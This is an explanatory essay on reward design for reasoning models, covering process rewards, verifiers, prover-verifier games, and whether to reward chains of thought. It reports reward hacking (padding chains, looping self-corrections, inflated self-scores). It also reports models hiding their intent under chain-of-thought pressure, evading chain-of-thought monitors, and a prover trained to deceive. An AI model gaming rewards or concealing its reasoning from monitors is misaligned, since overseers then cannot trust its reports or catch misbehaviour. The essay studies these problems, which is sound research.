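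Examples can also make a model rely more on its chain. Yu and colleagues chose eight puzzle tasks on which RLVR had left both causal importance and sufficiency close to zero. They asked OpenAI's o3-mini to explain solutions as if teaching a student, and trained Qwen2.5-3B on between 2 and 512 of these explanations before RLVR. They left the final answers out of the training text, so that the model would learn a way of reasoning and not the answers themselves. These are the approximate scores at the end of RLVR:

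| Expert chains used for SFT | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 0.3 without examples to between 0.5 and 0.63 with the larger sets. After 64 examples and RLVR, the model's reasoning for the grid puzzle showed the grid after each operation instead of only a general plan.

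Two to eight examples can hardly teach a model eight kinds of puzzle. The improvement from so few suggests that the model could already write more concrete chains but seldom did, and that the outcome reward alone did little to encourage them. With 64 or more examples, the model may also have learned new methods, which would help explain the higher accuracy. On these tasks, readability and accuracy improved together. But a stronger model or a person has to write the examples, and RLVR can still erode what the model learned from them, as GRPO did on one type of maze in Valmeekam and colleagues' experiments.

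### Rewarding chains that the model uses

Yu and colleagues also tried to get the same improvement without expert examples, by adding one of their two measures to the reward during RLVR:

$$r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha \cdot \text{sufficiency} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \beta \cdot \text{causal importance}$$

To save computation, they cut each chain at only ten points when calculating causal importance, instead of after every token. A weight of 1 worked best for both rewards. Each reward raised the measure it was based on and generally raised the other measure too, while accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. The chains also contained more intermediate steps specific to the task. On tasks that the model almost never solved, neither reward reliably improved accuracy. This makes sense because neither reward contains information about how to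 solve the problem.

A model can exploit a sufficiency reward by copying the question into its chain, which makes the question itself unnecessary. Yu and colleagues therefore built a stricter measure that removes any paraphrase of the question from the chain before the test. Scores on the stricter measure also rose, so copying can't account for the whole improvement.

Other loopholes remain. Sufficiency doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, and with a weight of 1 it counts as much as correctness:

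| | Chain is sufficient | Chain is not sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 1 | 0 |

A clear argument for a wrong answer thus gets the same reward as a right answer with a vague chain. Accuracy held up in the experiments, probably because writing out the steps rarely makes a puzzle harder to solve. Where the two goals conflict, a developer could give the sufficiency reward only for correct answers, but then a model that is nearly always wrong would get little feedback on its chains.

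A model could raise its causal importance score by padding. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.1 until the decisive step in a chain and 0.9 after it. If that step comes just before the third of the ten cuts, causal importance is about 0.11. If the model adds enough useless text before the same reasoning that the decisive step comes just before the last cut, the score rises to about 0.48, although the model relies on its reasoning equally in both cases. Yu and colleagues don't report such padding, but their runs were short, and a reward for causal importance would favour it in a longer run.

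### Rewarding each step

A process reward is the most direct way to make chains valid, because it depends on whether the steps are right. *VersaPRM* (2025) defines a *process reward model* as a function that gives each step a score between 0 and 1, based on whether the step is correct and logical and follows from the earlier ones. To get one score for the whole chain, a developer can take the lowest, last or average step score.

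A chain with step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 has a lowest score of 0.1, a last score of 0.9 and an average of 0.7. If the model adds 16 easy steps that score 0.9 each, the average rises to 0.86 even though the bad step is still there. The lowest score would stay at 0.1, but using it makes the whole chain's score depend on the judge's harshest score for any single step.

#### The first comparison

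Well before the term RLVR existed, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on primary-school word problems. In the outcome-only version, the model generated many solutions from a prompt containing five worked examples, then learned from those with correct final answers. The process-based versions used SFT on solutions written by people, sometimes followed by reinforcement learning with a process reward model trained on 9,856 steps that annotators had labelled.

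The grader missed a false statement in one solution from the outcome-only version. The model had to find how many face masks a man uses every two days if he uses two each time he goes out and goes out three times a day. It correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and gave the right answer, 12.

At test time, the researchers generated 96 solutions per problem and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model. They tried two reward models, one trained only on whether final answers were correct and the other on the annotators' step labels:

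| Training | How they chose the solution | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| SFT on human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome only | Answer-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| SFT on human solutions | Answer-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| SFT on human solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
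| SFT, then reinforcement learning with the answer-trained model | Answer-trained reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with the step-trained model | Step-trained reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows suggest that outcome feedback produces nearly as many right answers but more wrong steps behind them. The difference is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would fall to 7.9% if both annotators had to find an error and rise to 31.7% if one was enough. The outcome-based model also learned by trial and error, while the process-based model learned by imitation, so the process-based model's advantage could come from having learned to write as people do.

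The last two rows compare the two reward models when each is used for reinforcement learning after the same SFT, and the step labels made no visible difference. Uesato and colleagues found a reason in the answer-trained reward model, which agreed with the annotators' labels for individual steps 85% of the time but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Recognising sound steps was probably easier for the model than working out the answer, so it had learned to score the steps. The researchers warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers.

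In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues collected a large set of human step labels, PRM800K, and trained a process reward model on it, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits them with the first demonstration that checking steps improves mathematical reasoning, although Uesato and colleagues' step-trained model had already helped a little. Because human labels are expensive, later researchers automated them. A common method is to have a model continue from a given step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. The label then depends on final answers again, so a false step that doesn't keep the model from reaching the right answer still gets a good score.

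#### A process reward that produced contradictions

A process reward can make chains less coherent. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on the same kind of word problems with GRPO. Their process reward was the share of a chain's steps whose calculation matched one in the reference solution, with a penalty for chains over 1.5 times as long as the reference. They compared it with an outcome reward and with weighted mixtures of the two. They checked accuracy on 1,319 questions and the quality of the chains on 45:

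| Reward | Accuracy | Chains free of contradictions and unsupported jumps |
|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 33.1% | 56% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | not reported |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% | not reported |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |

The process reward helped the model find the right approach. In one question, James needs crepe paper for the border of a 20-by-15-foot rectangle. The outcome-only model calculated the area, 300 square feet, while the process-only model found the perimeter, 70 feet. But the process-only chains were also the longest and contradicted themselves most often. A reward for matching calculations doesn't depend on whether those calculations fit together, so a model can earn it with a chain that moves between several correct calculations without connecting them.

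The paper's abstract says the process-only chains were more valid than the outcome-only ones, but its results show the opposite. Of 45 chains, 10 were valid with the process reward and 18 with the outcome reward. These results are shaky because the sample is small and each figure comes from a single training run. The process-only model also had the lowest share of steps matching the reference on those 45 questions, which is odd because that is what its reward measured. The mixture with a 10% outcome reward did well on both accuracy and validity, so it would be a good candidate for a larger test.

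#### Checklists for individual steps

Xie and colleagues, who counted the wrong steps in Qwen3-8B's solutions, proposed a process reward based on checklists, or *rubrics*. They had GPT-5 solve each of about 16,000 problems several times, compare its successful and failed attempts, and use the comparison to write a rubric for that problem. Each rubric gives points for standard good steps, deducts points for known mistakes, and adds a bonus for things like checking the result by a second method.

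During training, a smaller judge model decides which rubric items each output meets and which step each item belongs to. The software adds up the points for each step and compares them with the points for the same-numbered step in the other outputs for that question. The result changes the advantage of that step's tokens only:

$$\text{advantage of a token} = \text{advantage from the final answer} + \text{standardised rubric score of its step}$$

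Suppose that two of four outputs are correct, so the final answer contributes +1 to the advantage of each token in the correct outputs and −1 in the wrong ones. In one of the correct outputs, the second step scores −0.5 for a known mistake, while the other three second steps score 0. Standardised, these scores become −1.73 for the mistaken step and +0.58 for the others. The mistaken step's tokens therefore have an advantage of 1 − 1.73 = −0.73, so training discourages them, while the rest of that output keeps its positive advantage from the correct answer. This addresses the problem that GRPO gives every token in an output the same credit. Training still discourages a sound second step in an output with a wrong answer, but less than before, because its advantage is −0.42 instead of −1.

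Step-wise rubrics also improved accuracy. Across six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 72.5% with step-wise rubrics, compared with 67.3% for the same training recipe with an outcome reward and 69.0% with a single rubric score for the whole output. A model with 32 billion parameters averaged 75.8% with step-wise rubrics, 72.3% with the outcome reward and 73.1% with the single rubric score. The improvement over the single rubric score was largest on benchmarks with longer solutions.

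The single rubric score also led to reward hacking. It gave credit for visible effort such as checking and correcting, and the 8-billion-parameter model learned to do these things excessively. After training, its outputs averaged 25 self-correction phrases, up from about one before, and 48.1% of the outputs looped. Step-wise rubrics reduced the average to 15 phrases and the looping rate to 26.5%.

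The evidence that step-wise rubrics make reasoning more valid is much thinner. Xie and colleagues report that the share of outputs with a correct answer and no wrong step rose from 34.5% with the single rubric score to 46.7% with step-wise rubrics. These figures come from 29 and 30 outputs on AIME problems, and much of the rise comes from extra correct answers:

| Model | Correct answers | Correct answers with no wrong step |
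|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | 4 |
| Single rubric score | 12 | 10 |
| Step-wise rubrics | 14 | 14 |

The difference between 10 out of 12 and 14 out of 14 could easily be chance. The comparison also doesn't include a model trained with an outcome reward alone, so it can't show whether step-wise rubrics produce sounder reasoning than ordinary RLVR.

A step that looks like a second check may earn the rubric bonus even if it checks nothing, and its tokens then get a higher advantage. Xie and colleagues therefore make too strong a claim when they argue that no output can inflate its overall advantage by gaming the rubric, because the rubric score doesn't affect the part of the advantage that comes from the answer. Comparing steps by their number can also mislead, since the second step of one solution may serve a different purpose from the second step of another. But some such comparison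 is necessary. When Xie and colleagues left it out, training collapsed and the model put its whole solution into a single step.

### Grading whole proofs

A grader that reads a whole proof can reward validity without splitting the text into parts. DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1-Zero's training, but in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a *verifier*, a model that lists the problems in a proof and predicts its score. They trained it with reinforcement learning on a sample of proofs that mathematicians had scored 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if fundamentally flawed.

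The verifier's own reward had the same weakness as an answer-checking grader. It depended on the predicted score, so a verifier could correctly give a bad proof 0 while describing errors that weren't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader, a *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the listed problems were real and justified the score. They multiplied its verdict into the verifier's reward:

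$$R_{\text{verifier}} = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score with invented faults receives little or no reward. The average quality of the verifier's criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier that measured this quality was also used to train the verifier, so the improvement partly reflects that training.

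The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs and assesses them. The proof's score determines 76% of the reward, and the other 24% depends on how accurate and well founded the model's assessment is. Suppose the model writes a proof worth 0.5 and the meta-verifier fully approves of the accompanying analysis. If the model gives itself 0.5, it earns 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 = 0.62. If it gives itself 1, it earns 0.50. Before Shao and colleagues added this reward, the model tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

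The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results are much better evidence of valid reasoning than a score for final answers. The model needed a lot of computation to achieve them, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 checks of each proof, followed by up to 16 rounds of revision.

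A model could still earn the reward with an error too subtle for the verifier to find. To help the verifier keep up as the proof writer improved, Shao and colleagues ran it many times on new proofs, used the meta-verifier to confirm the problems it found, and trained it on the resulting labels. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels replaced human ones. The reward also applies only to the finished proof and the self-assessment, so any working that the model writes beforehand could be as untidy as R1-Zero's.

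### Writing for a weaker reader

Another approach is to train a model to write solutions that a much weaker model can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in 2024, before R1-Zero, with primary-school mathematics problems (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*).

They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on correct answers alone. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each question in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible while still ending in the right answer. People who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on, especially on questions the model often got wrong.

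The game is played between a *prover*, which writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the *verifier*, which judges them. The prover always tries to convince the verifier, but its prompt tells it to be either helpful and write correct solutions or sneaky and write wrong ones. In each round of training, the verifier first learns to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions by earlier provers, and then the prover learns to convince the new verifier.

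In the version that worked best, the prover's reward depends on $V'$, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the batch. For a helpful prover it is

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer is correct} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer is wrong} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

and the signs in the first two lines are reversed for a sneaky one. A correct solution that is less convincing than average earns −1, while a wrong one with $V' = 0.5$ earns −0.5. The reward can thus punish an obscure right answer more than a convincing wrong one. A version that put correctness first trained less well, possibly because the sneaky and helpful solutions soon differed in style, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

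By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the starting model. The prover was much more accurate than the starting model but less accurate than the model trained on correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap in accuracy the *legibility tax*. Part of the gap may come from their method. The helpful and sneaky provers were one model with different prompts, and training it to give wrong answers on request may have made it less accurate when it was asked for correct ones.

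The verifier also had to be the right size. The game worked when the verifier's pre-training had used roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth as much computation as the prover's. When it had used only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the provers were weak and hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor, perhaps because the prover could too easily predict the verifier's mistakes.

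Legibility here means that a reader can tell whether the final answer is right. Kirchner and colleagues defined a correct solution by its answer alone, so the verifier learned to accept solutions with the right answer even when a step was invalid. The mask solution with "2 days in a day" would have counted as a good example. The game also trains a model to deceive. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover's errors became subtler and people caught fewer of them, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the human study had design flaws.

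Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a developer could avoid the tax by separating the chain of thought from the solution the reader has to check. The model could then reason in whatever way produces the most correct answers and write a clear justification afterwards. DeepSeek did something similar for R1's cold-start examples, using DeepSeek-V3 to turn each chain into a concise solution without adding new steps. Readers would get a clear argument, but they couldn't be sure that the chain behind it was readable or that the model used that argument to reach its answer.

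## What do these cases show about specifying a reward?

Training pushes a model towards outputs with higher rewards. When outputs earn the same reward, the model's initial tendencies and chance largely determine which becomes common. A grader that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to every chain of thought that ends in the right answer, so training may settle on any of them.

Every reward produces ties like this, and most are harmless. For example, developers don't care whether a model calls an unknown $x$ or $n$. A tie is a fault only if the developer would have preferred one of the tied outputs.

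### Incomplete rewards and wrong rewards

Let $r$ be the reward, and let $U$ be the value a developer would place on an output after reading all of it, including the chain. Suppose the developer prefers output $a$ to output $b$, so $U(a) > U(b)$. The reward can then stand in one of three relations to that preference:

| Reward | Description | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| $r(a) > r(b)$ | Right for this pair | Favours $a$ |
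| $r(a) = r(b)$ | Incomplete | May settle on either |
| $r(a) < r(b)$ | Wrong | Favours $b$ |

More training usually makes the effects of a wrong reward worse, because the model gets better at producing $b$. An incomplete reward doesn't push the model toward or away from the quality it leaves out. A developer can fix this by adding a small term for that quality, since even a small term breaks the tie between outputs that the reward scored equally. A term added to fix a wrong reward has to be large enough to outweigh the mistake.

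R1-Zero's reward did not account for language mixing. A correct solution that switched between English and Chinese earned the same reward as one entirely in English, although DeepSeek considered the mixed one harder to read.

DeepSeek seems to have run into a wrong reward when it trained a model to be helpful. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company trained the reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses to non-reasoning questions. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times, and the company kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It also roughly balanced the overall lengths of winning and losing responses so that the reward model wouldn't simply prefer longer ones.

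Reward hacking occurred anyway. A chart in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* shows the helpfulness score rising over about 700 training steps while the model's success rate on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces falls. The success-rate axis runs only from 28% to 36%, so the fall is probably no more than eight percentage points. DeepSeek attributes the reward hacking to biases or inaccuracies in the learned reward model.

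That is plausible, but the chart doesn't establish it. A helpfulness score isn't supposed to measure programming ability, so the model may have lost some of that ability simply from training on other things. The evidence would be stronger if people's own ratings of the responses fell while the learned score kept rising. DeepSeek's remedies do fit the distinction between the two faults, since it limited the model's exposure to the helpfulness score and added a new reward to reduce language mixing.

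Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, instead define a reward hack as an output that receives a higher reward in training than it would under a *true reward*, which correctly implements the task's intent. Both rewards depend only on the question and the final output, so the chain of thought doesn't affect whether an output counts as a hack.

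Extending this definition to chains would make it harder to distinguish incomplete rewards from wrong ones. A right answer after a mixed-language chain would receive 1 in training and slightly less from a true reward that included readability. It would therefore count as a hack, even if training had never rewarded it more than the same answer after a readable chain. Comparing pairs of outputs avoids this problem.

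### When an incomplete reward becomes a wrong one

A reward can be incomplete for individual outputs but wrong on average. Suppose that mixing languages raises the chance of a correct answer by $\Delta$, and that the developer would give up as much as $\lambda$ in accuracy to have the chain in one language. An outcome reward favours mixing whenever $\Delta > 0$, but the developer wants it only if $\Delta > \lambda$. The reward therefore favours the wrong habit whenever

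$$0 < \Delta < \lambda$$

DeepSeek's language consistency reward implies a $\lambda$ of ten percentage points when a tenth of a chain's words are in another language. R1-Zero's original reward favored this kind of language mixing whenever it raised accuracy, which by that standard was a mistake if the gain was less than ten points. Leaving a quality out of the reward is safe only if the model can have that quality without getting fewer answers right.

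False positives fall between the two faults. A lucky correct answer gets the same reward as one with a valid chain of reasoning, so among correct answers the reward is merely incomplete. But a lucky answer also gets a higher reward than a sound solution with a slip in its last line. That ranking is reasonable if the developer only wants the answer to this question, but wrong if the developer wants a model that can solve the next one, where the sound method is more likely to work.

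Suppose a model can use a sound method that answers 60% of questions correctly, or a rule of thumb that answers 70% of training questions correctly but only 30% of new ones. An outcome reward favours the rule of thumb, so accuracy on new questions ends up at 30% instead of 60%. If the rule of thumb answered only 50% of training questions correctly, the same reward would favour the sound method. A developer can therefore make the reward more likely to favour sound methods, without changing the grader, by choosing training questions whose answers are hard to guess.

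### Was anything misspecified?

One could object that DeepSeek asked for correct answers and got them. It left the reasoning unconstrained partly to observe how the model would develop by itself. On this view, it is unfair to criticize R1-Zero's chains of thought for flaws that the reward was never meant to prevent.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, describes how developers treat the chain during reinforcement learning largely as they treat a model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes between input and output. Training shapes both only through their contribution to a rewarded answer. This supports the objection, because nobody considers a reward misspecified just because a model's activations are unreadable.

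The objection is sound for R1-Zero as an experiment, but people soon found other uses for the chains. One is to show users how the model reached its answer. DeepSeek says it used cold-start examples for R1 mainly for "product-driven" reasons, with an emphasis on user experience. A student who reads a chain to learn a method also needs the steps to be valid, and may already have the answer.

Reasoning chains also become training data. DeepSeek trained its smaller models on data that included 395,285 mathematics examples, averaging 6,094 tokens each. The final answer normally takes up only a few of those tokens, so almost everything the smaller models learned to imitate was text that an accuracy reward doesn't measure.

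DeepSeek had changed its definition of a correct output by the time it collected these examples. For some questions, it had DeepSeek-V3 judge which outputs to keep, with instructions that a correct answer must match the reference in both reasoning and conclusion. An answer counted as incorrect only if it contained major errors or missed the point of the question, so the instructions did not cover an answer with the right conclusion but one small false step in its reasoning.

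Overseers use a model's chains of thought as evidence of what it is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that monitoring these chains for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. Korbak and colleagues write that chains can also reveal flaws in a test, such as when the model remembers the answers or realises it is being tested.

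These uses answer the objection, but they also show that a reward can be complete only for a particular purpose, because a chain that is ideal for one purpose may be poor for another. Students benefit from an argument without dead ends, while an overseer may learn most from the dead ends. When DeepSeek rewrote R1-Zero's chains in a conversational style, it made them better for users but less useful as a record of how R1-Zero had worked.

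DeepSeek also sees possible value in R1-Zero's untidy raw chains. It acknowledges that they may have potential beyond "current human priors", meaning people's present assumptions about how to reason. One argument for this is that any constraint on the chain rules out some chains, so the most accurate chain that remains can't be better than the most accurate chain overall.

But training doesn't necessarily find the most accurate chain, and a constraint can help it find a more accurate one. On the puzzles where RLVR alone had left Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning vague, training the model to imitate clear explanations before RLVR made it more accurate. DeepSeek doesn't report testing its suggestion. One test would be to rewrite R1-Zero's chains in plain language, keep every step, and have the model answer from both versions. If it did better with the originals, the rewriting would have removed something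 useful.

### A proof with every step checked

Rewarding valid steps would not necessarily make the reasoning legible. Arguments are easier to follow when each step follows from the last, but a recent proof shows that valid reasoning can still be very hard to read.

Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has passed an exhaustive check against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has so many steps that people generally check it with software, and Lean is a programming language for this purpose.

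On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof, about 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's model Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proven never to accept a false one.

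Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* describes a further check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors. The proof is therefore as clearly valid as reasoning can be.

The proof is also almost unreadable. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge published no accompanying paper. Alpöge had mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted that the number was a joke and that most of the material was probably unnecessary; the real length is about 60,000 pages.

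Mathematicians began writing explanations at once, but these were still incomplete in early December. Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that leaves one arithmetic bound unproved.

Five days after the original release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the formal proof in two much shorter editions:

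| Version | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|
| Original | About 17 million |
| Readable edition | About 300,000 |
| Compact edition | About 76,000 |

All three versions contain the same theorems. Lean accepts both the original and the compact edition, although the original is more than 200 times as long. The edition written for readers is about four times as long as the compact one, so the shortest proof isn't the most legible either.

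If Lean's verdict were a training reward, the accepted versions would all score the same. A process reward that judged every step perfectly would also give all valid chains the same score. It would eliminate false positives, but how readable the reasoning was would still depend on the model's habits and chance. The Lean code is a finished proof rather than a chain of thought, and Alpöge chose to publish it in that form, so the example doesn't show how often training makes reasoning unreadable.

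De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that, to count as a proof, an argument must be intelligible to people and give them insight. They also point out that mathematicians' proofs often contain gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes. Human proofs can thus be legible without being fully valid, the opposite of a valid proof that people can't follow.

A developer who redefined "proof" would still have to measure legibility, and there is no agreed way to do that. Roytburg and colleagues note that researchers define legibility inconsistently. Some use an AI judge to estimate whether a person could follow the reasoning, while others ask people directly, so a developer who rewards legibility has to decide who the reader is.

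### Should developers reward the chain itself?

Some developers reward the chain directly. DeepSeek justified its language consistency reward by saying that people prefer chains in one language, and accepted slightly worse performance to get them. The general argument for such rewards is that chains may not stay legible if training doesn't favour legibility.

Korbak and colleagues describe the same risk. They write that earlier training methods shaped models almost entirely through text that people had written or rated. Outcome rewards lack that connection to human readers, so chains of thought may become less legible as developers do more reinforcement learning. That would also make oversight harder. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) identifies illegible reasoning, encoded reasoning and reasoning that a model never writes down as a primary way monitoring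 can fail.

Korbak and colleagues nevertheless urge caution about rewarding the chain, because an unrewarded chain may reveal information that training has removed from the model's outputs, such as an intention to misbehave. Developers train outputs to look helpful and harmless, so a harmless-looking output is weak evidence that the model is harmless. A chain that no reward measures isn't under the same pressure. Leaving the chain out of the reward allows mixed languages, but it may also make the chain more informative.

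OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) recommends against applying strong direct pressure to chains of thought until researchers understand it better. OpenAI found that such pressure can lead a model to hide its intent and keep misbehaving. Light pressure sometimes made models more capable and better aligned, but OpenAI warns that developers would struggle to notice when the hiding began. If a company wants to show users a presentable version of the chain, OpenAI suggests having a separate model summarise it.

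Part of the disagreement comes from treating different rewards as if they were the same. A language consistency reward depends on the language of the chain of thought, not on what it reveals about the model's plans, so OpenAI's finding is only indirect evidence against that reward. OpenAI's warning applies much more directly to R1's harmlessness reward, which also covered the reasoning. That reward came from a model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

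Korbak and colleagues think a developer might reasonably use a process reward if it greatly improved a model's behaviour and made its chain only slightly less informative. They also point out that a developer can affect the chain without rewarding it. Because the same parameters produce the chain and the output, training the output to look good may change the chain as well. People who see chains while rating outputs may also be influenced by them, and a reward model trained on those ratings can pass the influence on.

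Yan and Hewitt found that a chain of thought can become uninformative even when only the output is rewarded. They trained pairs of models from the same starting point, one with a true reward and the other with a wrong one. When the models with the wrong reward exploited it, a monitor that read their chains of thought detected the exploitation in only 18% of cases on average. The wrong rewards directly contradicted the task's instructions. Most developers' mistakes would be subtler, so the figure may not apply to ordinary training.

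OpenAI, by contrast, had found that models often openly stated their plans to cheat on programming tasks. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks that require written reasoning from tasks where a model merely tends to write it, and this distinction may explain the difference. Yan and Hewitt's models could learn fairly simple behaviours that needed little planning, while the cheating OpenAI detected often took several steps.

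Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy that doesn't reward the chain. They gave another model a sample of outputs and their rewards, had it describe what the reward actually favoured, and added that description to the questions during training. This improved their two measures of how informative the chains were by an average of 24 and 42 percentage points. The developer doesn't need to know in advance what is wrong with the reward.

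A model trained to write legible chains of thought might learn to write a readable argument while reaching its answer some other way. Its chain would then no longer be evidence of how it reached the answer. To rule this out, a developer would have to show that the model still relies on its chain after such training. Results on small puzzles are somewhat encouraging, since rewarding Qwen2.5-3B for chains that another model could follow also made it rely on them more. But shaping a chain can also backfire, as o3's strangest loops seem to come largely from its later safety training.

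Developers who leave the chain of thought out of the reward have to explain why it would stay readable and informative. Korbak and colleagues argue that pre-training gives models a strong habit of using words as people do. R1-Zero's chains fit that explanation better than the gibberish that spread during Meta's training. GPT-6 Astra is harder to explain this way, because its chains became less revealing, apparently without significant direct pressure from the reward.

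Korbak and colleagues propose that developers measure how informative a model's chains of thought are and go back to an earlier copy of the model if the measure falls. This would still select for chains that score well, but only weakly, because choosing among ten saved copies is a single decision, whereas DeepSeek graded millions of outputs to train R1-Zero. The selection could grow stronger if a company repeated it for every model and trained each new model on the previous one's chains.
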